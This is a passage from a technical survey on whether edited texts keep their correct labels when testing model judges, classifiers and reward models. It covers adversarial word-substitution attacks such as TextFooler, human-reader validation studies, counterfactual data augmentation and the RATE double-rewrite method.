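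A false-alarm rate of 38% suggests that fewer than 38% of the altered texts were spoiled. A spoiled text is more likely than a sound one to produce a violation, because even a perfect model should answer it differently. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 tests have spoiled texts. If 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950 produce violations, about 30% of the reported violations are false, although only 5% of the texts were spoiled. Checking a random sample of rewrites will therefore tend to make a list of failures look more reliable than it is, so the check has to cover the reported failures themselves.

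Repeating a test does not remove these false alarms either. Cho and colleagues reran the failing tests until each had ten results. They found that 21% of the real faults appeared all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad input. A bad input is the same on every run, while a real fault can appear on some runs and not others because the model's answers vary randomly.

Mathematics allows much firmer guarantees. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test programs that search for the best plan within limits such as a budget. Raising the budget can't make the best plan worse, because the old plan is still available. A program whose result gets worse must therefore be wrong. In their experiments, these tests flagged none of the correct programs. A rival method, which flags a program if its result moves by less than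 5% after an extreme change, flagged 54.9% of the same programs. But Li and Hai's tests found only 56.1% of the main types of error.

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to bring similar guarantees to ordinary language. In their tests, a model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises. They warn against simply swapping words, because "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not. Their method instead writes the premises in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and applies a rule that preserves logical meaning. A language model then translates the result into English. One such rule turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".

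The guarantee does not cover the translation from logic into English. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two sources of false reports: semantic drift, when the English no longer matches the logic, and parsing errors, when a program misreads the tested model's answer. They sampled 360 of 4,613 violations and found four cases of drift and one parsing error, a false-report rate of about 1.4%. However, GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. If GPT-5.4 missed drift in 5% of the other 306, there would be about 15 more false reports, and the rate would be close to 6%.

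Even a perfect translation would guarantee only that the same conclusions follow. One rule adds "or" and a false statement to a conclusion, which produces sentences such as "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." This is logically equivalent to the sentence without the last clause, but it is clearly a worse response to a user. Logical equivalence therefore would not guarantee that the rewritten response keeps its preference label when the other response is close in quality.

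### Three conditions for a valid test

Ludwick and Hsiao break the guarantee into parts that can fail separately. Their system, SANE, writes recipes that each specify a change and its expected effect on a model judge's score, then writes texts that follow them. In one toxicity test, the original is a neutral report on a neighbourhood energy programme. The new version adds an insult without swearing, saying that a local association functions at the level of a daycare room. The recipe's expected effect is that the toxicity score should not fall by more than a small allowance for noise.

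A test is valid only if it meets three conditions:

- $A$: the recipe and its expected effect suit the criterion that the judge is supposed to apply.
- $Z$: the new text carries out the recipe.
- $I$: the expected effect applies to this particular text.

The ocean-animals example shows how each can fail. Suppose the criterion is whether a response names two species, and the recipe is to delete one word and expect the same verdict. "Dolphin shark." meets the second and third conditions. "Dolphin and." also follows the recipe, but it names only one species, so the expected effect does not apply. "Shark." does not follow the recipe, because it deletes two words. If the criterion were good grammar, the recipe itself would be unsuitable.

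Ludwick and Hsiao estimate the chance that a test meets all three conditions by multiplying the chance of passing each, given that it has passed the ones before:

$$\Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z) = 0.812 \times 0.708 \times 0.987 \approx 0.567$$

SANE wrote 133 recipes for five criteria, and 108 of them (81.2%) suited their criterion. With ten texts per recipe, those 108 produced 1,080 texts. About 765 of these carried out their recipe, and about 755 also supported the expected effect. All 133 recipes would have produced 1,330 texts, and 755 is about 57% of that (the paper gives 0.568).

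Most of the losses occurred because the text did not make the change that its recipe called for. This happened in nearly three in ten texts, even though Claude Opus 5 wrote them. When the recipe was suitable and the text followed it, the expected effect almost always applied. The Judge Reliability Harness, a comparison system with a fixed library of recipes, had a similar overall yield of 0.606.

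These probabilities also come from a model judge. For each decision, Ludwick and Hsiao asked GPT-5.2 three times and took the majority answer. Voting can remove a random error in one call, but not an error that all three share. They acknowledge that human annotation would provide an independent estimate of the panel's error, but they have no such estimate. The true share of valid tests could therefore be higher or lower than 57%.

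They offer indirect evidence that the approved tests are useful. They ranked 11 model judges on faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source) by how many of the tests each passed. The ranking closely matched one from a benchmark with human labels (rank correlation 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match). The match could be this close even if a fair number of the tests were invalid, as long as the invalid ones did not favour the weaker judges.

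## Adversarial text attacks: similarity scores checked by human readers

A rule such as adding a space before every full stop makes the same kind of edit each time, so a researcher needs to judge only the rule. An adversarial attack is a program that tries many edits to a text until a model changes its answer, and nobody reads all the candidates. The program measures how similar each edited text is to the original, and researchers assume that the label still holds if the score is high enough. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups of researchers asked people to check this assumption, and the readers often disagreed with the scores. These studies dealt mainly with classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews.

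### How TextFooler works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. It needs only the label and confidence that the classifier returns for each text, not access to the classifier's internals. Researchers later used it against reward models too.

One of its targets was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show what TextFooler did to the review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT had classified it as negative with 83.9% confidence. The attack takes five steps:

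1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If deleting a word lowered the confidence from 0.84 to 0.60, the word's importance would be 0.24. The program then ranks the words by importance, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. For the most important word, it lists up to 50 words with similar meanings.
3. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech.
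4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and removes those that make the sentence too different from the original.
5. It sends the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the program returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the version that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

One substitution was enough for this review. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT classified the result as positive with 99.8% confidence.

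Steps 2 and 4 both rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 between words. For sentences, they used the Universal Sentence Encoder, as Wu and colleagues later did in reWordBench.

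An attack on a classifier $F$ succeeds if the altered text $X'$ meets two conditions:

$$F(X') \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X, X') \geq \epsilon$$

Pathmanathan and Huang's definition of a reward-model failure has the same structure, but it requires the rewrite to keep its preference class. The text-attack definition uses a similarity threshold, $\epsilon$, instead of that judgment.

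The paper is inconsistent about which texts the program compares in step 4. According to the description, it compares each new version with the original. In the pseudocode, it compares each new version with the previous one, which would allow small losses to add up over several substitutions.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on a set of short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. The 11.5% figure is meaningful only if the original labels are still correct for the altered reviews.

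### What a similarity score can miss

"Hardly memorable" is a complaint, but "just memorable" is ambiguous, so BERT's change of answer was somewhat justified. A clearer case comes from BAE, an attack that uses a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of attacks on classifiers, gives the example of a 33-word review whose author was "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". The classifier's label switched from negative to positive, and the attack counted as a success. But the new review is positive, so both labels were correct.

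This edit would pass most of the automatic checks that attacks use in place of a human judge. It met BAE's threshold for sentence similarity. A grammar checker would find no errors, and the edit would fall within a limit on the number of edits because it changed only one word.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, trace the problem to the training of sentence encoders, much of which consists of predicting text from its context. "Good" and "bad" can both complete "This movie is so ...", so sentences with opposite meanings can get similar embeddings. TextFooler partly avoids this by filtering with word embeddings designed to keep opposites apart, but BAE has no such filter.

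Herel and colleagues found that up to 70% of the texts altered by attacks did not keep their original meaning. They built another encoder by combining seven classifiers trained on labelled data. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" tend to appear under different labels, so this encoder separates them better. It raised the rate of attacks that also satisfied human annotators by a factor of 1.2 to 5.1.

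### Asking people about meaning

Jin and colleagues had two human judges label a shuffled mix of original texts and texts altered by TextFooler. For the film reviews, the two versions received the same label 92% of the time. The judges also rated each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0), and the film reviews averaged 0.91.

Morris and colleagues thought "similar" was the wrong word. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The "satisfied" review shares 32 of its 33 words with the original, so a reader could reasonably call the two similar and still deny that they mean the same thing.

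Morris and colleagues showed people the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older attack averaged 2.70. The researchers had proposed 4, "agree", as the minimum for a valid edit.

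Neither study asked people both questions about the same texts, so the effect of the wording alone is uncertain. The closest comparison is their results for short film reviews. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.37 in the later study, or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 in the earlier one. But the attacks targeted different classifiers, which could account for some of the gap.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 as measured by a different encoder, and added a grammar checker. The average rating for the film reviews rose to 4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Across five datasets, the success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points.

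The word limit had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on film reviews would have been 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar checker. The grammar checker therefore excluded very few attacks that the other limits allowed.

The fall shows how strongly the number of reported failures depends on where researchers set the limit. It does not show that nearly all the original successes were invalid, because a stricter limit also excludes good edits. For example, a faithful paraphrase with a sentence similarity of 0.95 would fail the new test. Excluding such edits makes the oracle less complete, in Barr and colleagues' sense.

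Different limits can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the older attack, but TextFooler's advantage came from accepting more doubtful edits. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, the older one did slightly better. Its success rate was 95.0% under the loose limits, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler, and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 10.6%.

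Spoiled edits may also harm models trained on them. Morris and colleagues attacked 9,595 training reviews and obtained 7,382 altered reviews under the loose limits and 825 under the strict ones. They added each set separately to the training data with the original labels. BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with the larger set and rose slightly with the smaller one. Wrong labels are a plausible cause, but the sets also differed greatly in size.

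### Asking people for the label

Asthana and colleagues asked people for the label directly. Their collection contains 1.5 million successful attacks, made with twelve methods against classifiers of sentiment and abuse. Five workers rated each of 5,581 texts from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic it was, seeing only the altered text. They counted the label as preserved if the median rating fell on the side of 3 that matched the original label, or at exactly 3 for texts originally labelled neutral.

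By this measure, the attacks preserved 67.6% of the labels overall. They preserved about 81% in each of the three abuse datasets, but only 48% to 52% in the sentiment datasets. Abuse may be harder to remove by accident. For example, one attack changed "moron" to "moon" in an insulting comment, but the comment was still insulting because it went on to call its readers fools with small brains.

The design may also have favoured the abuse datasets. The researchers attacked only comments labelled toxic, so a worker who rated everything as toxic would have preserved every label. For positive and negative reviews, a middling rating counted as a lost label even if the attack had not made the review any less clear. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of the unaltered texts, so readers cannot tell how many labels the workers would have "lost" without any attack.

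For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, both original reviews and versions altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Participants saw one text at a time and labeled it positive or negative. Their labels matched the dataset's for 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks can't be responsible for all of this. Suppose that attacks truly reverse a share $s$ of the reviews, and that readers make mistakes equally often on altered and original texts. Then

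$$0.888(1 - s) + 0.112s = 0.719$$

which gives $s \approx 0.22$. The same calculation for BAE, where readers matched the original label only 55.4% of the time, gives about 43%.

The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label, which is evidence against relying on edit limits to preserve the label.

### Why the rates differ

Two other projects reported much lower rates of valid edits. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Around 90% of the altered texts either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. These included ambiguous texts and texts with a clearly different label, and the researchers removed both kinds before publishing their benchmark.

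A similarly low rate comes from CheckThat! 2024, a competition that included attacks on misinformation classifiers. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, describe one team's entry. The competition scored each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed (0 or 1)} \times \text{similarity of meaning} \times \text{similarity of spelling}$$

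BLEURT, a program that estimates similarity of meaning, gave the team's texts average scores ranging from 0.68 to 0.86. Human annotators chose "preserves the meaning" for only 11% of the texts. Their other options were "changes the meaning" and "no sense".

In a sample the team examined, about half the edits introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". Another quarter reversed a statement. These changes matter a great deal to a fact-checker, even if the rest of the text is intact.

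The scoring method helped hide the changes in meaning. For long texts, BLEURT compares the sentences one pair at a time and averages the results. If five sentences stay the same and score 1 while a sixth is reversed and scores 0, the average is still 0.83. The annotators judged the whole text, so one false sentence could lead them to say the meaning had changed.

This entry was atypical of the texts that annotators judged. In the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, which covers the same task, a majority of annotators found the meaning preserved in 318 of 680 examples (47%). Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52.

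Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the attacks, texts and readers vary. But Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether the altered reviews preserved the originals' meaning, on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The table compares the answers to both questions. Participants answered them about different samples of each attack's output.

| Attack | Readers who gave the original label | Average rating for preserved meaning |
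|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Readers gave reviews altered by the Kuleshov attack their original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews. Yet they rated the attack's preservation of meaning at about 2, "somehow". A review can lose or change many details and still be clearly negative. Someone who only needs the sentiment label to hold could therefore accept many edits that someone who needs the meaning to stay the same would reject.

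CLARE tied for last on both questions, but in the CheckThat! entry it consistently received higher automatic similarity scores than the team's other method. A researcher who chooses between attacks by similarity score might therefore pick one that often fails to preserve the label.

Researchers can get very different results even when they ask the same question about the same attack. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 85.9% of readers' answers for TextFooler matched the original label. Asthana and colleagues found that TextFooler preserved only 41% and 43% of labels in their two sets of film reviews. The answer options may explain part of the difference. In the Asthana study, a reader who found a garbled review neither positive nor negative could choose 3 on the five-point scale, which counted as a lost label. In the Dyrmishi survey, the same reader had to choose positive or negative,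 and a guess would match the original label about half the time. The studies also attacked different classifiers and recruited different readers.

Whether a word change preserves the label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that changing "kid" to "girl" would seldom affect the sentiment of a review. But the same change can alter the label in an entailment task, because "a girl is running" doesn't follow from a premise that mentions only a running kid. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which changes the correct label even though it keeps the meaning, if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

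For preference labels, none of these questions is quite the right one, because readers would have to compare the altered response with its rival.

### The opposite error

Attacks like TextFooler look for edits that make a model change its answer when it should not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite error, in which an edit changes the correct label but the model's answer stays the same. A classifier that still called the "satisfied" review negative would have made this error. A search that counts only changed answers can't find such cases.

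Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model to avoid one error can cause the other. A common way to make a model robust is to train it to give the same answer to every input within a certain distance of the original. This is safe only if the distance measure agrees with the oracle. Let $O(x)$ be the correct label for input $x$ and $d$ the distance. The measure is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its label than to any input that does not:

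$$O(x) = O(x_1) \neq O(x_2) \quad \Rightarrow \quad d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

Limiting the number of changed words does not ensure that a rewrite keeps its label. Changing one word in the review "I was dissatisfied with the film" gives "I was satisfied with the film", which has the opposite label. The paraphrase "The movie left me disappointed" keeps the label but takes six word edits. Any limit that allows the paraphrase therefore also allows the reversal, and a model that gives the same answer to everything within six edits gets the reversal wrong. A limit of zero excludes the reversal, but then the training does nothing to stop the model from misclassifying the paraphrase.

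In general, let $\epsilon^*$ be the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label. If the measure is misaligned at that input, some other input with the same label lies farther away than $\epsilon^*$. No single limit then protects against both kinds of error, because a model robust only up to $\epsilon^*$ may still mislabel the farther input, while a model robust beyond $\epsilon^*$ will mislabel the nearest input with a different label.

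Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned similarity measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a measure and one correctly labelled example from each class, a program could label any new input correctly by finding the nearest example. This fits the results of Herel and colleagues, whose encoder improved on the others by learning from labels. A partly aligned measure can still be useful, but people have to check where it fails.

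Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on images of handwritten digits, for which researchers had already built very robust models. They altered images to look like other digits and asked 40 people to label them. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated method succeeded on 37% of images, and alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%.

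One of the models had been mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of that size. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated images, but it agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but accuracy in the proof meant agreement with the original labels, which were no longer correct for many of the altered images.

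Robust models also did worse than an ordinary one in another test, where the researchers changed a small number of pixels and kept the images that people now read as a different digit. The ordinary model agreed with people on 80% of these images, while five models designed to resist small changes agreed on 27% to 58%. Training against larger changes lowered agreement. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data raised it, but the models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

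The experiment used images, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for text, but the argument applies to any measure of distance, including the similarity scores used for rewrites. A reward model would make the opposite error if it kept ranking a response first after an edit had made that response worse than its rival. Wu and colleagues penalize a model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. When the paraphrase is worse than the original, this penalty could encourage the error by training the model to ignore the loss of quality.

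## Counterfactual data augmentation: deciding which edits change the label

A model that has learned to ignore small edits may also ignore those that change the label. One remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited copies of existing texts to the training data, some with the original label and some with a new one. For example, if "The acting is superb" comes from a positive film review, "The acting is truly superb" should also be positive, while "The acting is supposed to be superb" should be negative.

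Someone has to decide which edits change the label and which preserve it. If an edit meant to reverse the label fails to do so, the model learns to react to a change that readers would ignore. If an edit meant to preserve the label reverses it, the model learns to ignore a change that readers would notice. Researchers therefore need to test a judge on both kinds of edit.

### Edits written by people

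Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) produced the best-known human-edited data in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. The last rule matters because a review written from scratch would differ from the original in many ways, and a model could not learn which difference changed the sentiment. Many edits were tiny. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the film's rating from 3 stars to 8.

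The researchers sampled 2,500 reviews and gave each to two workers. Over four weeks they read every revision themselves and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. They approved neither revision for 60 reviews, and picked one approved revision at random for each of the other 2,440.

They also collected edits for natural language inference, the task of labeling whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Starting from 2,500 sentence pairs, workers revised the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Three new workers then checked every revised pair. The researchers accepted unanimous judgments and decided the rest themselves. They dropped about 9% of the original pairs because they lacked a full set of valid revisions, which left 9,064 revised pairs. The whole project cost $10,778.

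Kaushik and colleagues report an "inter-editor agreement" of 25.5% for the film reviews. This measures how much two workers' edits overlapped in position, so the low figure does not imply that they disagreed about labels. The researchers divided the number of positions that both workers changed by the number that at least one changed. If one worker changes the third and eighth words of a review and another changes the eighth and twelfth, they share one position out of three, so their agreement is 33%, even if both revisions are clearly positive. Two workers might instead both replace "hardly" in "hardly memorable", one with "truly" and the other with "just". Their edits would overlap completely, but only the first result is clearly positive.

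The 2% rejection rate is the better evidence about labels, though it comes from researchers who knew each revision's intended label.

A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of original reviews and 92.0% of revised ones correctly.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, a related resource for testing models. Experts, usually the people who created the dataset, make small edits to test examples that typically change the correct label. These experts know what the labels are supposed to mean, but there are too few of them to edit a large training set.

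### Predicting when the label flips

A cheaper option is to have a program make the edits and to assume the labels stay the same. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, compared making this assumption with using a classifier trained to predict the new label.

Their pairwise classifier receives the original text, its label and the edited text. The fuller version also receives an existing classifier's predictions for both texts. Seeing the pair makes the task easier, because the classifier can learn that adding "supposed to be" tends to reverse praise without judging the whole review again. People labelled 100 edited texts to train the pairwise classifier, which then labelled about 900 more. The researchers used all 1,000 to train a sentiment classifier, which they tested on reviews from other sources.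 The table shows the sentiment classifier's error rates.

| Labels for the edited training texts | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter | IMDb contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited texts used | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Assumed unchanged, except after negation | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Existing classifier's answers | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Pairwise classifier | 7.2% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 6.0% |
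| Pairwise classifier, with edits chosen for uncertainty | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 5.5% |

With assumed labels, the edited texts made results worse on all five sets. Using the pairwise classifier's labels reduced the errors, and choosing edits that were hard for the classifier to label reduced most of them further. The results in the last row therefore reflect both better edits and better labels.

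Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the quality of the edited texts their method labelled. In one of their examples, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labelled positive and the same sentence with "not" is labelled negative. A reader might well say that neither sentence gives an opinion of a film. Training on the predicted labels helped, but that is only indirect evidence that readers would agree with those labels.

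### Comparing model judges with people

Researchers now often let a language model write the edits and another model, or even the same one, check them. The usual measure of success is the label flip rate, the share of edited texts whose label has changed:

$$\mathrm{LFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i' \neq y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of edited texts, $y_i$ is the correct label of the $i$-th original text, and $y_i'$ is the label that the judge gives its edited version. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The rate depends on the judge, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Truth or Twist?* which judges' results are closest to people's.

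Five language models from the Qwen and Llama families edited texts from three datasets: news articles with four possible topics, film reviews and inference pairs. Each model used two editing methods. The researchers compared 15 judge models and sorted them by their relationship to the model that had written the edits:

- The judge is the same model.
- It belongs to the same family, such as a larger Qwen model judging a smaller one.
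- It is a distilled version, with the same size and architecture but extra training on text from a stronger third model.
- It is independent and has had extra training (fine-tuning) on the dataset in question.
- It is independent and has had no such training.

Ninety native English speakers then labelled samples of 45 edited texts for each combination of model and dataset. At least two people were supposed to read each text, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. But the numbers seem to allow only one reading per text, because 90 people with 15 texts each make 1,350 judgments, and the results cover 1,350 texts (30 samples of 45).

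Independent judges without fine-tuning did best. Their flip rate was the closest to the human rate about 2.2 times as often as it was the furthest from it. This ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for independent judges with fine-tuning. But even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human rate by an average of 22.78 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic augmentation still needs human oversight.

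The judges usually reported more flips than people did for film reviews, but always fewer for inference pairs. (The paper describes its differences as the judge's rate minus people's, but the figures are people's rate minus the judge's.) People counted all 450 edited inference pairs as flipped, so a judge that called every edit a flip would have matched them perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the readers, in which case part of the gap is human error.

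The comparison also covers only overall rates, not individual texts. If people and a judge each count 60 of 100 edited texts as flips, the gap is zero, but they could still disagree on as many as 80 texts. A gap of 23 points on the same texts would mean disagreement on at least 23% of them, and possibly far more.

In the main results, however, the judges' rates came from a larger collection of texts than the samples people read. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 45-text samples and reached the same conclusion about independent judges. The gaps remained wide, and in one sample of film reviews, people found flips in 62% of the texts while the judges found them in 84% to 93%.

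### Why a better classifier was not a better judge

A model can label news articles more accurately than another and still be worse at noticing when an article's topic has changed. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models fine-tuned on the news dataset, scored about 95% on ordinary articles (by F1, a measure of accuracy), while Phi-4, an independent model without fine-tuning, scored 80%. But Phi-4's flip rate, the share of texts in which it found a changed topic, was closer to people's in all ten comparisons on news. In one of them, people found flips in 80% of the texts, Phi-4 in 61% and BERT in only 35%.

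Wang and colleagues suggest that exposure to the dataset may have biased the fine-tuned judges. A related explanation is that classifying edited articles takes different skills from classifying ordinary ones. In one of their examples, a language model tried to turn a baseball report into business news. The pitcher Randy Johnson now strikes out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters", but the Arizona Diamondbacks still beat the New York Mets. Team names are an excellent clue to the topic of an ordinary article, but an edit can leave them in place while changing the words around them, so a classifier that relies heavily on such clues may miss the change. Kaushik and colleagues' network had failed on revised reviews in much the same way.

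The edit arguably failed here, because a reader might still label the article sports. The judge, a distilled Llama model, was uncertain between sports and business and labeled it business. Even perfect accuracy on ordinary articles would not establish the right label for a text like this.

Judges without fine-tuning did not do better on every dataset. On film reviews, BERT usually came closer to human judgments than Phi-4 did. A researcher choosing a judge therefore needs a human-labelled sample of edits from the task at hand, because knowing whether the judge was fine-tuned is not enough.

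Better judges also did not reliably produce more useful training data. When Wang and colleagues trained a new BERT model on each judge's labels, those from the fine-tuned judges generally gave the best accuracy on ordinary news and film reviews, perhaps because these judges resembled the model being trained. On edited news texts with human labels, all 35 models trained with edited texts did worse than the one trained without them (at most 30.1%, against 30.7%).

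### Changing a prediction or changing a label

Some researchers use a flip rate that counts an edit as valid if it changes a particular classifier's answer, without anyone judging what the correct label is. This makes sense for explaining the classifier, since the edit shows what would have led to a different decision, but it is a weaker basis for training data.

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) measured validity as the share of edits that a classifier assigned the intended new label. Their system hides the words that matter most to the original label and has a language model fill the gaps. When it could hide up to half the words in film reviews, 93.2% of its edits were valid by this measure, compared with 93.4% of human-written edits. But people who rated 50 examples found the human edits more valid. Treviso and colleagues also used a classifier to discard unsuccessful edits.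 For inference pairs, this raised one version's validity from 75.5% to 96.4%, above the 93.9% for human edits. The filtered edits may not be better than the human ones, because one classifier selected them and another scored them, and the two may share errors.

iFlip, a later system from two of the researchers behind *Truth or Twist?* and a colleague, makes the classifier part of the editing process. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe a loop:

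1. A language model edits a text to fit a target label.
2. A classifier labels the result. If it gives the target label, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that influenced it most, and tries again.

With one language model, this changed the classifier's answer on 73% to 80% of news articles, compared with 31% for a method that makes a single attempt.

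An adversarial attack also stops when a classifier changes its answer, but the attacker assumes that the correct label has stayed the same, while the user of iFlip assumes that it has changed. The edit from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in the earlier film review would count as a success under both methods, but only one of these assumptions can be true, and someone has to read the text to tell which.

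iFlip's user study did not ask for this judgment. Three people rated edits of ten news articles for qualities such as how well they explained the classifier's decision, but did not label them.

The training results suggest that the flip rate doesn't fully measure how useful edited examples are for training. With three different kinds of feedback, iFlip changed the classifier's answer on 96.4%, 96.8% and 98.4% of film reviews. Models trained on the three sets classified 71%, 90% and 72% of human-annotated counterfactuals correctly, respectively, compared with 50% without augmentation. For inference pairs with edited premises, every version of iFlip lowered accuracy on the human-annotated set, while human edits raised it from 33% to 51%.

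### Rewriting a response twice

Rewriting responses for reward models raises the same problem, because a language model rarely changes only what it was told to change. When asked to make a response more cheerful, it may also correct the spelling. If the reward model then gives the rewrite a higher score, either change could be the cause.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a way to measure how much one attribute affects a reward model's scores without requiring perfect rewrites. A language model rewrites each response to reverse the attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. The researchers compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, because both rewrites should share side effects such as corrected spelling.

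Let $w$ be 1 if the original response $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w')$ be a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w'$. For each response, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

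In both cases, $\delta$ is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. The average of $\delta$ over all responses is the estimate for the reward model.

Reber and colleagues tested the method with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

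| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes the reward model appear to penalize vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from single rewrites became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

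The proof that the method gives the right average assumes that the unintended changes follow the same pattern whichever way the language model is rewriting and whatever text it starts from. It also assumes that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. Spelling fits the first assumption well, because once the errors are gone, the second rewrite has nothing left to correct.

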